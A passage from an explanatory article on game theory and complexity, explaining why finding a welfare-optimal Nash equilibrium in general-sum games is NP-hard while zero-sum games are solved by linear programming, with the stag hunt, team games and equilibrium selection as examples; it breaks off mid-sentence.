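# Why computing a welfare-optimal equilibrium in general-sum games is harder than computing a minimax equilibrium

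## Games, equilibria and what counts as a hard problem

An equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. A welfare-optimal equilibrium is one that gives the players the largest total payoff of any equilibrium in the game. A game can have several equilibria, some good for everyone and some poor for everyone, so a person who has found one may still want to know whether a better one exists. This question doesn't arise when two players have exactly opposed interests, because each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. A standard method also finds an equilibrium of such a game quickly. When the players can gain or lose together, equilibria can differ in value, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the best one.

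The difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters when someone has to find it. A biologist can treat an equilibrium as the resting state of an animal population without supposing that any animal worked it out. In economics, the equilibrium is often an agreement among rational players. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) points out that the players may negotiate this agreement, hear it from a third party or look it up in a guide, but in each case a person or a machine with limited time had to find it first.

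### Games as tables

A normal-form game is a table of payoffs. Each player has a list of actions, and all players choose simultaneously. For every combination of actions, the table has one number per player, which measures how much that player values the result.

The stag hunt is a standard example. Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or hares. Catching the stag takes both of them. A hunter can catch hares alone, and does a little better when the other hunts the stag. One hunter picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

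| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player need not settle on one action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions that have positive probability. If the row player chooses row $i$ with probability $x_i$, the column player independently chooses column $j$ with probability $y_j$, and $R_{ij}$ is the row player's payoff in that cell, then the row player's expected payoff is

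$$\sum_{i,j} x_i \, y_j \, R_{ij}.$$

If both hunters choose by tossing fair coins, each of the four cells comes up a quarter of the time, and each hunter's expected payoff is (4 + 0 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

In a zero-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and both get 0 for a draw. A general-sum game has no such restriction. The cells of the stag hunt add up to 8, 3, 3 and 4, so the hunters' combined payoff is higher in some cells than in others.

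Social welfare is the sum of the players' expected payoffs. For two players with payoff tables $R$ and $C$ and mixed strategies $x$ and $y$, *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) defines it as $x^{T}Ry + x^{T}Cy$. In a zero-sum game this sum is zero for every pair of strategies, so there is nothing to maximise.

Adding payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff to one player counts as much as a unit to another. Pareto dominance doesn't need this assumption. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. No other equilibrium can Pareto-dominate one with the highest welfare, since the dominating equilibrium would have a larger sum. But an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates may not have the highest welfare. If one equilibrium gives two players payoffs of 10 and 1 and another gives them 5 and 5,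 neither dominates the other, though their welfare is 11 and 10.

### The three equilibria of the stag hunt

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen mixed strategies, each a best response to the others. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium.

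To find all the equilibria of the stag hunt, let $q$ be the probability that the column player hunts stag. The row player then expects a payoff of $4q$ from stag and $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$ from hare. Stag is better when $4q > 2 + q$, or $q > 2/3$. Hare is better when $q < 2/3$, and the two are equally good when $q = 2/3$. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player.

If the row player hunts stag with probability 1, the column player's only best response is stag. Stag is also the row player's best response to stag, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 4 each. By the same reasoning, if the row player hunts hare with probability 1, the equilibrium is both hunting hare, with a payoff of 2 each. Otherwise the row player mixes. A player mixes only between actions that do equally well, so $q$ must be 2/3. The column player is then mixing too, so the row player's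 probability of stag must also be 2/3. Each hunter's expected payoff is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3.

Welfare is therefore 8 in the stag equilibrium, 4 in the hare equilibrium and 16/3 in the mixed one. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium to the mixed one, and the mixed one to the hare equilibrium. But if each expects the other to hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch, because hunting stag alone lowers a hunter's payoff from 2 to 0.

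Checking a proposed equilibrium is much less work than finding one. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so if no single action improves on a player's current payoff, no mixture does either. To check the mixed equilibrium above, we compute that stag and hare both give 8/3 against a hunter who chooses stag two times in three, then do the same for the other player. A game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns requires computing $m + n$ such payoffs.

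### What makes a problem hard

A computational problem is a family of questions of the same form, such as "given any payoff table, find a Nash equilibrium". Solving the stag hunt by hand answers only one of these questions. Complexity theorists study how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's size. They measure size by the length of the question's description, which Gilboa and Zemel count in digits.

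A two-player game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes $2mn$ payoffs to write down, so two players with 100 actions each need 20,000 numbers. The table grows exponentially with the number of players. Thirty players with two actions each have about a billion combinations of actions, and each combination needs thirty payoffs. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the table can still be impractical for such a game. The same problem arises in chess, because its rules fit on a few pages but its payoff table would be too large to store.

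An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants $c$ and $k$ such that it stops within $cn^k$ basic steps on every input of length $n$. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, compared the polynomial $100n^2$ with the factorial $n!$, the number of ways to put $n$ things in order. At $n = 6$ the polynomial is 3,600 and the factorial is 720, but at $n = 25$ the polynomial is 62,500 and the factorial is more than $10^{25}$. Doubling a computer's speed lets an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps handle an input only one unit longer in the same time, while an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps can handle inputs about 1.4 times as long.

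Many problems can be solved slowly by trying every possibility. In one of Roughgarden's examples, a company with 150 employees, many of whom do not get along, wants a committee of fifteen with no incompatible pair. There are more than $10^{15}$ possible committees, but anyone given a list of fifteen names can check its 105 pairs in an afternoon. A list that passes is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that the answer is yes, which a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a certificate. It contains all of P, because a verifier that can solve the problem in polynomial time needs no evidence. Nobody knows a general way to give similarly short evidence that no suitable committee exists.

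The most famous problem in NP is satisfiability: given a logical formula, is there a way to make its variables true or false so that the whole formula comes out true? Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, offered a small example with three clauses, all of which must hold:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$
- not $x_1$
- $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$

Setting $x_1$ false, $x_2$ true and $x_3$ false satisfies all three clauses, and that assignment is the certificate. Adding a fourth clause, "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", makes the formula unsatisfiable.

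Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction quickly translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. To reduce satisfiability to the committee problem, we create one employee for each entry in each clause, which makes six for the three-clause formula. Two employees are compatible if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as $x_1$ and "not $x_1$" would. The question is then whether there is a committee with as many members as there are clauses. For the three-clause formula, $x_2$ from the first clause, "not $x_1$" from the second and "not $x_3$" from the third are compatible, and together they give the satisfying assignment. With the fourth clause there are nine employees and no committee of four. A fast method for choosing committees would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability.

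To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability was the first natural problem shown to be NP-complete, and the committee problem, which the literature calls clique, followed soon after. Researchers have since proved tens of thousands of other problems NP-complete, nearly all by chains of reductions like the one above.

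An NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P equals NP, so every claim that such a problem has no fast algorithm assumes that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the question the biggest open problem in mathematics. Roughgarden considers the evidence that P and NP differ largely psychological. People have searched for decades for a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and nobody has found one, though a single such algorithm would give fast algorithms for all of them.

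Conjectures of this kind are sometimes refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that satisfiability with three literals per clause (3-SAT) takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation, and Anthropic (2026) followed with another, discovered by one of its AI models, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's running time is still far above any polynomial, so it does not refute P ≠ NP. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but as Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, its failure does not make them false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%, down from 97% before the refutation.

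NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but some methods may still be fast on the instances that arise in practice. Restricting the class of instances can also make a hard problem easy. For example, Roughgarden notes that deciding whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with high payoffs for both players is NP-complete in general, but linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time when the game is zero-sum.

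### Any equilibrium or the best one

"Solving a game" can refer to two tasks. The any-equilibrium problem is to find any Nash equilibrium of a given game, so in the stag hunt "both hunt hare" is a correct answer. The best-equilibrium problem is to find a Nash equilibrium that maximises some objective, usually social welfare. With that objective, only "both hunt stag" is correct.

In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) considered knowing only one equilibrium "far from satisfactory" for someone who designs the rules of a game and wants it to turn out well. There may be a better equilibrium that the designer could coax the players into, and there may be a worse one that would make the game less attractive.

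Finding the best equilibrium means maximising welfare over equilibria only, and a payoff table does not list them. We can find the cell with the highest welfare in one pass, by adding up the payoffs in each cell, but that cell may not be an equilibrium. For example, if we change the stag hunt so that a hunter who goes for hare while the other goes for stag gets 5 instead of 3, the cell where both get 4 still has the highest welfare. But each hunter would now leave it for 5, and hare is the better choice whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore "both hunt hare", with a welfare of 4.

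Complexity theorists usually study the best-equilibrium problem as a yes-or-no question: is there a Nash equilibrium with welfare of at least $k$? For the stag hunt, the answer is yes at $k = 8$ and no at $k = 9$. Gilboa and Zemel asked a slightly different question, whether some equilibrium gives *each* player at least $r$. The two criteria can select different equilibria. If one equilibrium gives the players 10 and 1 and another gives them 5 each, the first has the higher total, but only the second meets a threshold of $r = 5$.

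Finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard as answering the threshold question, because anyone who found that equilibrium could compute its welfare and compare it with $k$. Conversely, a fast method for the threshold question could be used repeatedly to locate the best welfare. For example, it could test whether some equilibrium has a welfare of at least 4, then at least 6, then at least 7, with each answer halving the remaining range.

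For two players, the threshold question is in NP, because an equilibrium that meets the threshold serves as a certificate. For example, "both hunt stag" proves that the stag hunt has an equilibrium worth at least 7, because each hunter would fall from 4 to 3 by switching and their payoffs of 4 add up to 8. Gilboa and Zemel proved their version of the question NP-hard in 1989, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved the same for welfare, even in symmetric two-player games. The any-equilibrium problem has no interesting yes-or-no form, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. It is hard in a different and apparently milder way. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) states that finding an equilibrium of maximum value is NP-hard, while finding an unconstrained one is in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution.

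In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give a given player the same expected payoff, as Roughgarden (2017) derives from the minimax theorem in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. Any equilibrium is therefore as good as any other, and a linear program finds one in polynomial time. A two-player general-sum game also always has an equilibrium, its payoff table is only twice as long, and the same short calculation checks an equilibrium, but finding the best one is NP-hard. The mixture of common and opposed interests can't fully explain this difference, because Gilboa and Zemel found that their threshold question becomes easy in the same games if a trusted mediator may coordinate the players' choices. Something about requiring the best equilibrium when players choose independently must make the problem too hard for linear programming.

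## Solving a two-player zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the player. Preparing for a hostile opponent and preparing for a selfish one are therefore the same task. Take the game in which the column player pays the row player these amounts, where a negative number means that the row player pays:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
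| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player has to announce an action in advance, they lose 1 either way, because the column player answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The row player does better by announcing only a mixed strategy. If they choose Top with probability $p$, their expected payoff is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ against Left and $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ against Right. The column player will pick whichever is smaller. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p = 2/5$. The row player then expects 1/5 whatever the column player does.

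If the column player announces first instead, the same calculation shows that choosing Left with probability 2/5 limits the expected payment to 1/5, and every other mixture allows a larger payment. The row player can guarantee 1/5 when announcing first and get no more than 1/5 when announcing second, so the order makes no difference.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game. If $R$ is the row player's payoff table, and $x$ and $y$ range over the two players' mixed strategies, his minimax theorem states that

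$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{T}Ry \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^{T}Ry.$$

On the left the row player commits first and the column player responds, and on the right the order is reversed. The common value of the two sides is the value of the game, $v$. It is easy to show that the left side can't exceed the right, because a player who moves second can still use any strategy that was available when moving first. The harder part of the theorem is showing that the two sides are equal.

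In a general-sum game, announcing a strategy first can even be an advantage. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both players move at once, the row player chooses Up because it is better against either column. The column player's best reply is Left, and each player gets 1. If the row player can make a binding commitment to Down, the column player chooses Right and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to playing Down with probability just above one half, Right is still the column player's better reply, and the row player's expected payoff rises to almost 2.5.

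### The two linear programs

The row player's problem involves the minimum of several payoffs, which is not a linear function of $x$. A standard device makes it linear. The player who moves second never needs to mix, so it is enough to consider the opponent's single actions. We then introduce one more variable, $u$, for the payoff that the row player can be sure of, and require it to be no larger than the payoff against any column:

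$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i R_{ij}x_i \ge u \ \text{ for every column } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The column player wants the lowest ceiling $w$ on the row player's payoff:

$$\text{minimise } w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j R_{ij}y_j \le w \ \text{ for every row } i, \quad \sum_j y_j = 1, \quad y_j \ge 0.$$

In the example, the row player's program has the constraints $2x_1 - x_2 \ge u$ and $-x_1 + x_2 \ge u$. The strategy $(2/5, 3/5)$ satisfies both with $u = 1/5$. Multiplying the first constraint by 2/5 and the second by 3/5, then adding them, gives $u \le \tfrac{1}{5}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{5}x_2$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $u$ is at most 1/5, so no strategy does better. The multipliers 2/5 and 3/5 are the column player's best strategy.

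This happens in every such game. If we weight the row player's constraints by any mixed strategy $y$ of the column player and add them, we get an upper bound on $u$. The column player's program finds the weights that give the lowest bound, and it is the dual of the row player's program. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program and its dual both have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. Both programs here have feasible solutions, because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints once $u$ is low enough or $w$ is high enough. So the largest $u$ equals the smallest $w$, which is the minimax theorem.

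Von Neumann's own proof used other methods. The connection with linear programming came in October 1947, when George Dantzig visited him to describe the subject, which Dantzig was then developing. Roughgarden, drawing on Dantzig's memoir, recounts that von Neumann responded with an impromptu lecture on the theory that lasted an hour and a half, and conjectured that linear programming and solving zero-sum games were equivalent problems.

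Leonid Khachiyan gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, so zero-sum games can also be solved in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's method grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was one of the main open questions in optimisation until OpenAI published one in November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of arithmetic operations needed to solve a zero-sum game is therefore polynomial in its numbers of rows and columns, however many digits the payoffs have.

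### Why one equilibrium is a complete solution

A minimax equilibrium consists of an optimal $x$ for the first program and an optimal $y$ for the second. It is a Nash equilibrium because $x$ guarantees the row player at least $v$ and $y$ limits the row player to at most $v$, so neither player can gain by switching strategies alone.

Every Nash equilibrium of the game also has this form. Let $(x, y)$ be one, and let $u$ be the row player's expected payoff. The column player can't lower $u$ by switching, so $x$ guarantees the row player at least $u$, which means $v \ge u$. The row player can't raise $u$ by switching, so $y$ holds the row player to at most $u$, which means $v \le u$. Hence $u = v$, and both strategies are optimal in their programs. All equilibria therefore give the row player $v$ and the column player $-v$.

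The same argument shows that an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one who plays badly or plays a strategy from a different equilibrium. However, it may not take full advantage of bad play. In the first example, if the column player always chooses Left, the row player could win 2 a round by playing Top, but wins an average of only 1/5 with the equilibrium strategy.

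Strategies from different equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are equilibria, then so is $(x, y')$. Since $x$ guarantees the row player at least $v$ and $y'$ limits the row player to at most $v$, the payoff at $(x, y')$ is exactly $v$. The row player cannot get more than $v$ by deviating while the column player uses $y'$, and the column player cannot push the payoff below $v$ by deviating while the row player uses $x$.

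None of this holds in the stag hunt, where the three equilibria differ in welfare. If one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium, the first gets nothing, and their pair of actions is not an equilibrium. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) regard a single equilibrium as a complete solution of a two-player zero-sum game, an approach that produced superhuman poker programs. They find this view much harder to defend when the players' interests are not opposed.

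### Choosing among the equilibria

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, and someone may prefer one of them for reasons that the payoffs leave out. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, uses a game with this payoff table for the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The row player must choose each row half the time, because any other mixture earns less than 1 against Middle or Right. The column player concedes 1 by always choosing Left, by splitting evenly between Middle and Right, or by mixing these two strategies. The column player's equilibrium strategies are all those with probabilities $(1-2t, \, t, \, t)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1/2.

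In general, $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium exactly when, for some number $w$,

$$\sum_i R_{ij}x_i \ge w \ \text{ for every } j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j R_{ij}y_j \le w \ \text{ for every } i,$$

with $x$ and $y$ probability distributions. The number $w$ has to be the value, because $x$ guarantees $w$ and $y$ concedes no more than $w$. All these conditions are linear, so the average of any two solutions is also a solution. The equilibria therefore form a convex set, which the Nash equilibria of a general-sum game usually do not.

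Convexity makes it easy to choose among equilibria for some objectives. If the objective is linear in the players' probabilities, such as $\sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_j b_j y_j$, we can maximise it under the constraints above by solving a second linear program. Suppose that Left wears out a machine, so the column player wants the equilibrium that plays Left least often. The program minimises $y_1$ and returns $t = 1/2$, an even split between Middle and Right. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, we can choose the best $x$ and the best $y$ separately.

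Many objectives depend on what the players do together. Suppose an outsider receives $W_{ij}$ when the players choose row $i$ and column $j$. The outsider's expected payoff is $\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,x_i\,y_j$, which multiplies one player's probabilities by the other's. This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x$ for a fixed $y$ and in $y$ for a fixed $x$, but it is not linear in the two together. For example, suppose two players each pick red or blue in a game where the payoffs are always zero, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The equilibria where both pick red and where both pick blue each give 1 to an outsider who is paid 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Halfway between these two equilibria, each player picks each colour with probability 1/2, and the outsider's expected payoff is only 1/2.

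If one player has only one equilibrium strategy, as the row player does in von Stengel's game, the objective is linear again. Otherwise the second linear program can't be used, and the problem can be NP-hard. A version of hide-and-seek shows why. One player hides in one of $n$ places and the other searches one of them, winning 1 from the hider if the places match. Each player also wears a red or a blue hat, which has no effect on the payoffs. In every equilibrium both players choose each place with probability $1/n$, but they may wear either hat at any place, so each player has $2^n$ equilibrium strategies that fix one colour per place.

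Now draw lines between some pairs of places, and let the outsider's payoffs be as follows:

- If the players choose the same place, the outsider gains $n$ when their hats match and loses $n$ when they differ.
- If they choose two places joined by a line, the outsider gains 1 when the hats differ and loses 1 when they match.
- Otherwise the outsider gets nothing.

Because the reward is large, the outsider does best when both players wear the same colour at each place. The problem is then to colour the places so that as many lines as possible join a red place to a blue one. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. So the best-equilibrium problem can be intractable even in a two-player zero-sum game, if the objective depends on joint outcomes and is not the players' total welfare, which is always zero.

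### From linear programs back to games

Linear programming solves zero-sum games, and one might hope for a simpler method that works only for games. Dantzig's result of 1951 nearly ruled this out, by translating linear programs into games. Take the program of minimising $c^{T}x$ subject to $Ax \ge b$ and $x \ge 0$. Its dual is to maximise $b^{T}y$ subject to $A^{T}y \le c$ and $y \ge 0$. Dantzig's game gives each player one action for every variable of the two programs and one extra action. The column player receives the following payments, where each entry stands for a whole block of numbers:

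| | Actions for $y$ | Actions for $x$ | Extra action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions for $y$** | $0$ | $A$ | $-b$ |
| **Actions for $x$** | $-A^{T}$ | $0$ | $c$ |
| **Extra action** | $b^{T}$ | $-c^{T}$ | $0$ |

Exchanging the players only changes the signs, so the game treats them alike and its value is zero. An equilibrium strategy splits into three parts, $y$, $x$ and the probability $t$ of the extra action. Since it guarantees at least zero against every row, it satisfies

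$$Ax \ge tb, \qquad A^{T}y \le tc, \qquad b^{T}y \ge c^{T}x.$$

If $t$ is positive, dividing by it gives feasible solutions $x/t$ and $y/t$ with equal objective values, so both are optimal. If $b^{T}y$ is greater than $c^{T}x$, at least one of the two programs is infeasible and neither has an optimal solution. But if $t = 0$ and $b^{T}y = c^{T}x$, we can't conclude anything about the programs from the strategy, as Dantzig pointed out.

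*On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (Elliott, Ickstadt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this: minimise $x_1$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, with both variables nonnegative. An optimal solution is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$. Yet always choosing the action that corresponds to $x_2$ is an equilibrium strategy of Dantzig's game with $t = 0$. The variable $x_2$ can increase without limit and without changing the objective, and the strategy represents this direction of growth instead of a solution.

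Adler (2010) closed the gap in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*. The paper rewrites the linear program as a search for nonnegative solutions to a system of equations. The uninformative case then arises only if the set of solutions, when there are any, is unbounded. Adler therefore capped the sum of the variables at a number large enough to keep at least one solution. For $m$ equations with whole-number entries no larger than $\theta$, a cap of $m(\sqrt{m}\,\theta)^m + 1$ is enough. With two equations and $\theta = 3$, this is 37. The cap grows very quickly, but the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially, so the translation is still efficient. Adler's other method uses no cap. It solves up to $n$ games in a row, where $n$ is the number of variables, and uses each uninformative answer to shrink the system.

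von Stengel later repaired Dantzig's game more directly, by giving the opponent one further action. It wins 1 against every action except the extra one, against which it loses a large number $M$. A strategy that concedes nothing on average must then choose the extra action with probability at least $1/(M+1)$, so $t$ can't be zero. If the program has no optimal solution, the value of the new game is positive, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy proves that one of the two programs is infeasible. Any fast method for zero-sum games is therefore also a fast method for linear programs in general.

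### Three players and teams

The argument for a complete solution requires the game to be both zero-sum and two-player. Suppose we add a third player to the stag hunt who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the hunters' combined payoff: −8, −3, −3 or −4, depending on the outcome. The game is now zero-sum, but the hunters' choices and payoffs are unchanged, so it has the same three equilibria, which still give the hunters different payoffs. Adding such a player turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of a two-player general-sum game, and finding the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff for two of its players is NP-hard.

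In a team zero-sum game, all members of one team receive the same payoff and members of the other team receive its negative, but every member randomises independently. Bridge is an example, because partners can't freely tell each other what they hold. If teammates could coordinate perfectly, each team would act as one player choosing a combination of actions, and the minimax theorem would apply. Without coordination, a team's payoff contains products of its members' probabilities, and different equilibria can give the team different payoffs. Suppose two teammates win 1 from the other team if they pick the same colour, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to pick red, which gives them 1, and also for both to choose by tossing coins, which gives them 1/2.

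In June 2026 Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, settled how hard it is to find some Nash equilibrium of such a game. Together with earlier work, their result gives this picture:

| Team sizes | Finding some equilibrium | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | polynomial time | none |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | exponentially small |
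| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | one over a polynomial |

A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game. CLS (continuous local search) is a class within PPAD. Its problems involve finding a point where small changes no longer improve a smooth objective. The error is how much a player may still gain by deviating. Allowing a larger error makes the task easier, so the hardness in the last row does not come from requiring extreme precision.

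Anagnostides and colleagues start from two known PPAD-hard problems, one of which asks for consistent values on the nodes of a circuit. They encode both in a polynomial that one side minimises and the other maximises, so that any point where neither side can improve by a small step yields a solution to one of the two problems. Some terms of this polynomial multiply three variables from the same side, which would require a team of three. They therefore replace each such term with an approximation built from many tangent lines, which needs products of only two variables. They then divide the variables between two players on each side and add payoffs that force teammates to hold matching copies.

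The problem is also hard in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved in 2011 that such games are hard when the players form three groups, with shared interests inside each group and zero-sum play between groups. The new result reduces the number of groups to two. It is not yet known whether the problem remains hard when the permitted error is a fixed constant.

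A team facing a single opponent usually wants its best equilibrium, called a team maxmin equilibrium. Finding it is NP-hard, whereas finding an arbitrary equilibrium of the same game is only CLS-complete.

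## Deciding whether any equilibrium will do

Someone who has found one equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can stop there. In the stag hunt there is still a choice to make, because welfare is 8, 16/3 or 4 depending on the equilibrium. A hunter who plays an equilibrium strategy may also get less than the equilibrium payoff:

| Hunter's strategy | Payoff in its equilibrium | Lowest payoff against any opponent |
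|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag two times in three | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| Always hare | 2 | 2 |

Only hunting hare gives a payoff that doesn't depend on the other hunter's choice, and hare belongs to the equilibrium with the lowest welfare. The equilibrium strategies are also not interchangeable, so hunters who follow different equilibria can end up with payoffs of 0 and 3. Advice to "play an equilibrium" is therefore incomplete until each player knows which one the others will play. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

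### How a whole group gets stuck

The definition of a Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by one player, not joint moves such as both hunters switching from hare to stag. An equilibrium can therefore be Pareto-dominated, with every player gaining if all moved together but nobody gaining by moving first. Even a large coalition may be unable to escape. If catching the stag takes ten hunters, nine who switch together still catch nothing. The encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* calls this a lock-in effect and attributes it to uncertainty about what others will do, not to a conflict of interest.

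The prisoner's dilemma also leaves both players worse off than they could be, but for a different reason. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if hunting hare against a stag hunter pays 5 instead of 3. In the only equilibrium, both players then hunt hare and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both hunted stag. If they promised each other to hunt stag, both would want to break the promise, and only an enforceable contract could hold them to it. In the original stag hunt, a hunter who trusts the other's promise has no reason to break their own. Choosing a better equilibrium can therefore help in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

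### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and focal points

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One is payoff dominance, which selects an equilibrium that Pareto-dominates every other. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag. Many games have no payoff-dominant equilibrium, because different players prefer different ones.

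Risk dominance compares what players lose by deviating. In a game with two players and two actions each, we multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone at each pure equilibrium (one where nobody mixes), and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. Here stag averages 2 and hare averages 2.5. The two criteria would agree on stag if catching it were worth more than 5 to each hunter.

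*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) explains that Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict. The argument is that all the players can see which equilibrium is best for everyone, and that the others see it too. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favoured risk dominance.

Models of populations that learn by trial and error support the later view. Suppose 30 people meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt, and each usually picks the better reply to what the population is doing but occasionally makes a mistake. If everyone hunts hare, about 20 people have to switch by mistake before stag becomes the better choice. If everyone hunts stag, about 10 mistakes are enough to make hare better. When each mistake has a small probability $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of these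 shifts are roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{20}$ and $\varepsilon^{10}$. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, proved results of this kind in 1993. But the conclusion depends on how people adjust. If they imitate whoever is doing well, the population may settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

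Talking may not settle the matter for the hunters. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should carry no information in some stag hunts, including this one. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 otherwise, so even that hunter would promise to hunt stag, to encourage the other to do so. If hunting hare gave the same payoff in both cases, the hunter would have no motive to mislead. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, cites two studies whose results support Aumann's conjecture.

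Neither criterion can choose between equilibria with identical payoffs, as when two drivers must keep to the same side of the road. Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people then look for a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons not in the payoff table. In a 1990 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden offered participants money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. Most wrote 1990 when asked to name a year and London when asked to name an English city. Participants with no partner to match were more likely to give their year of birth or home town. But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that, even with a focal point, minute differences between the players' payoffs may cause large coordination failures.

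### What people do in experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a larger stag hunt that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran with students at Texas A&M University. In each round, 14 to 16 players chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. A player's payoff in dollars was

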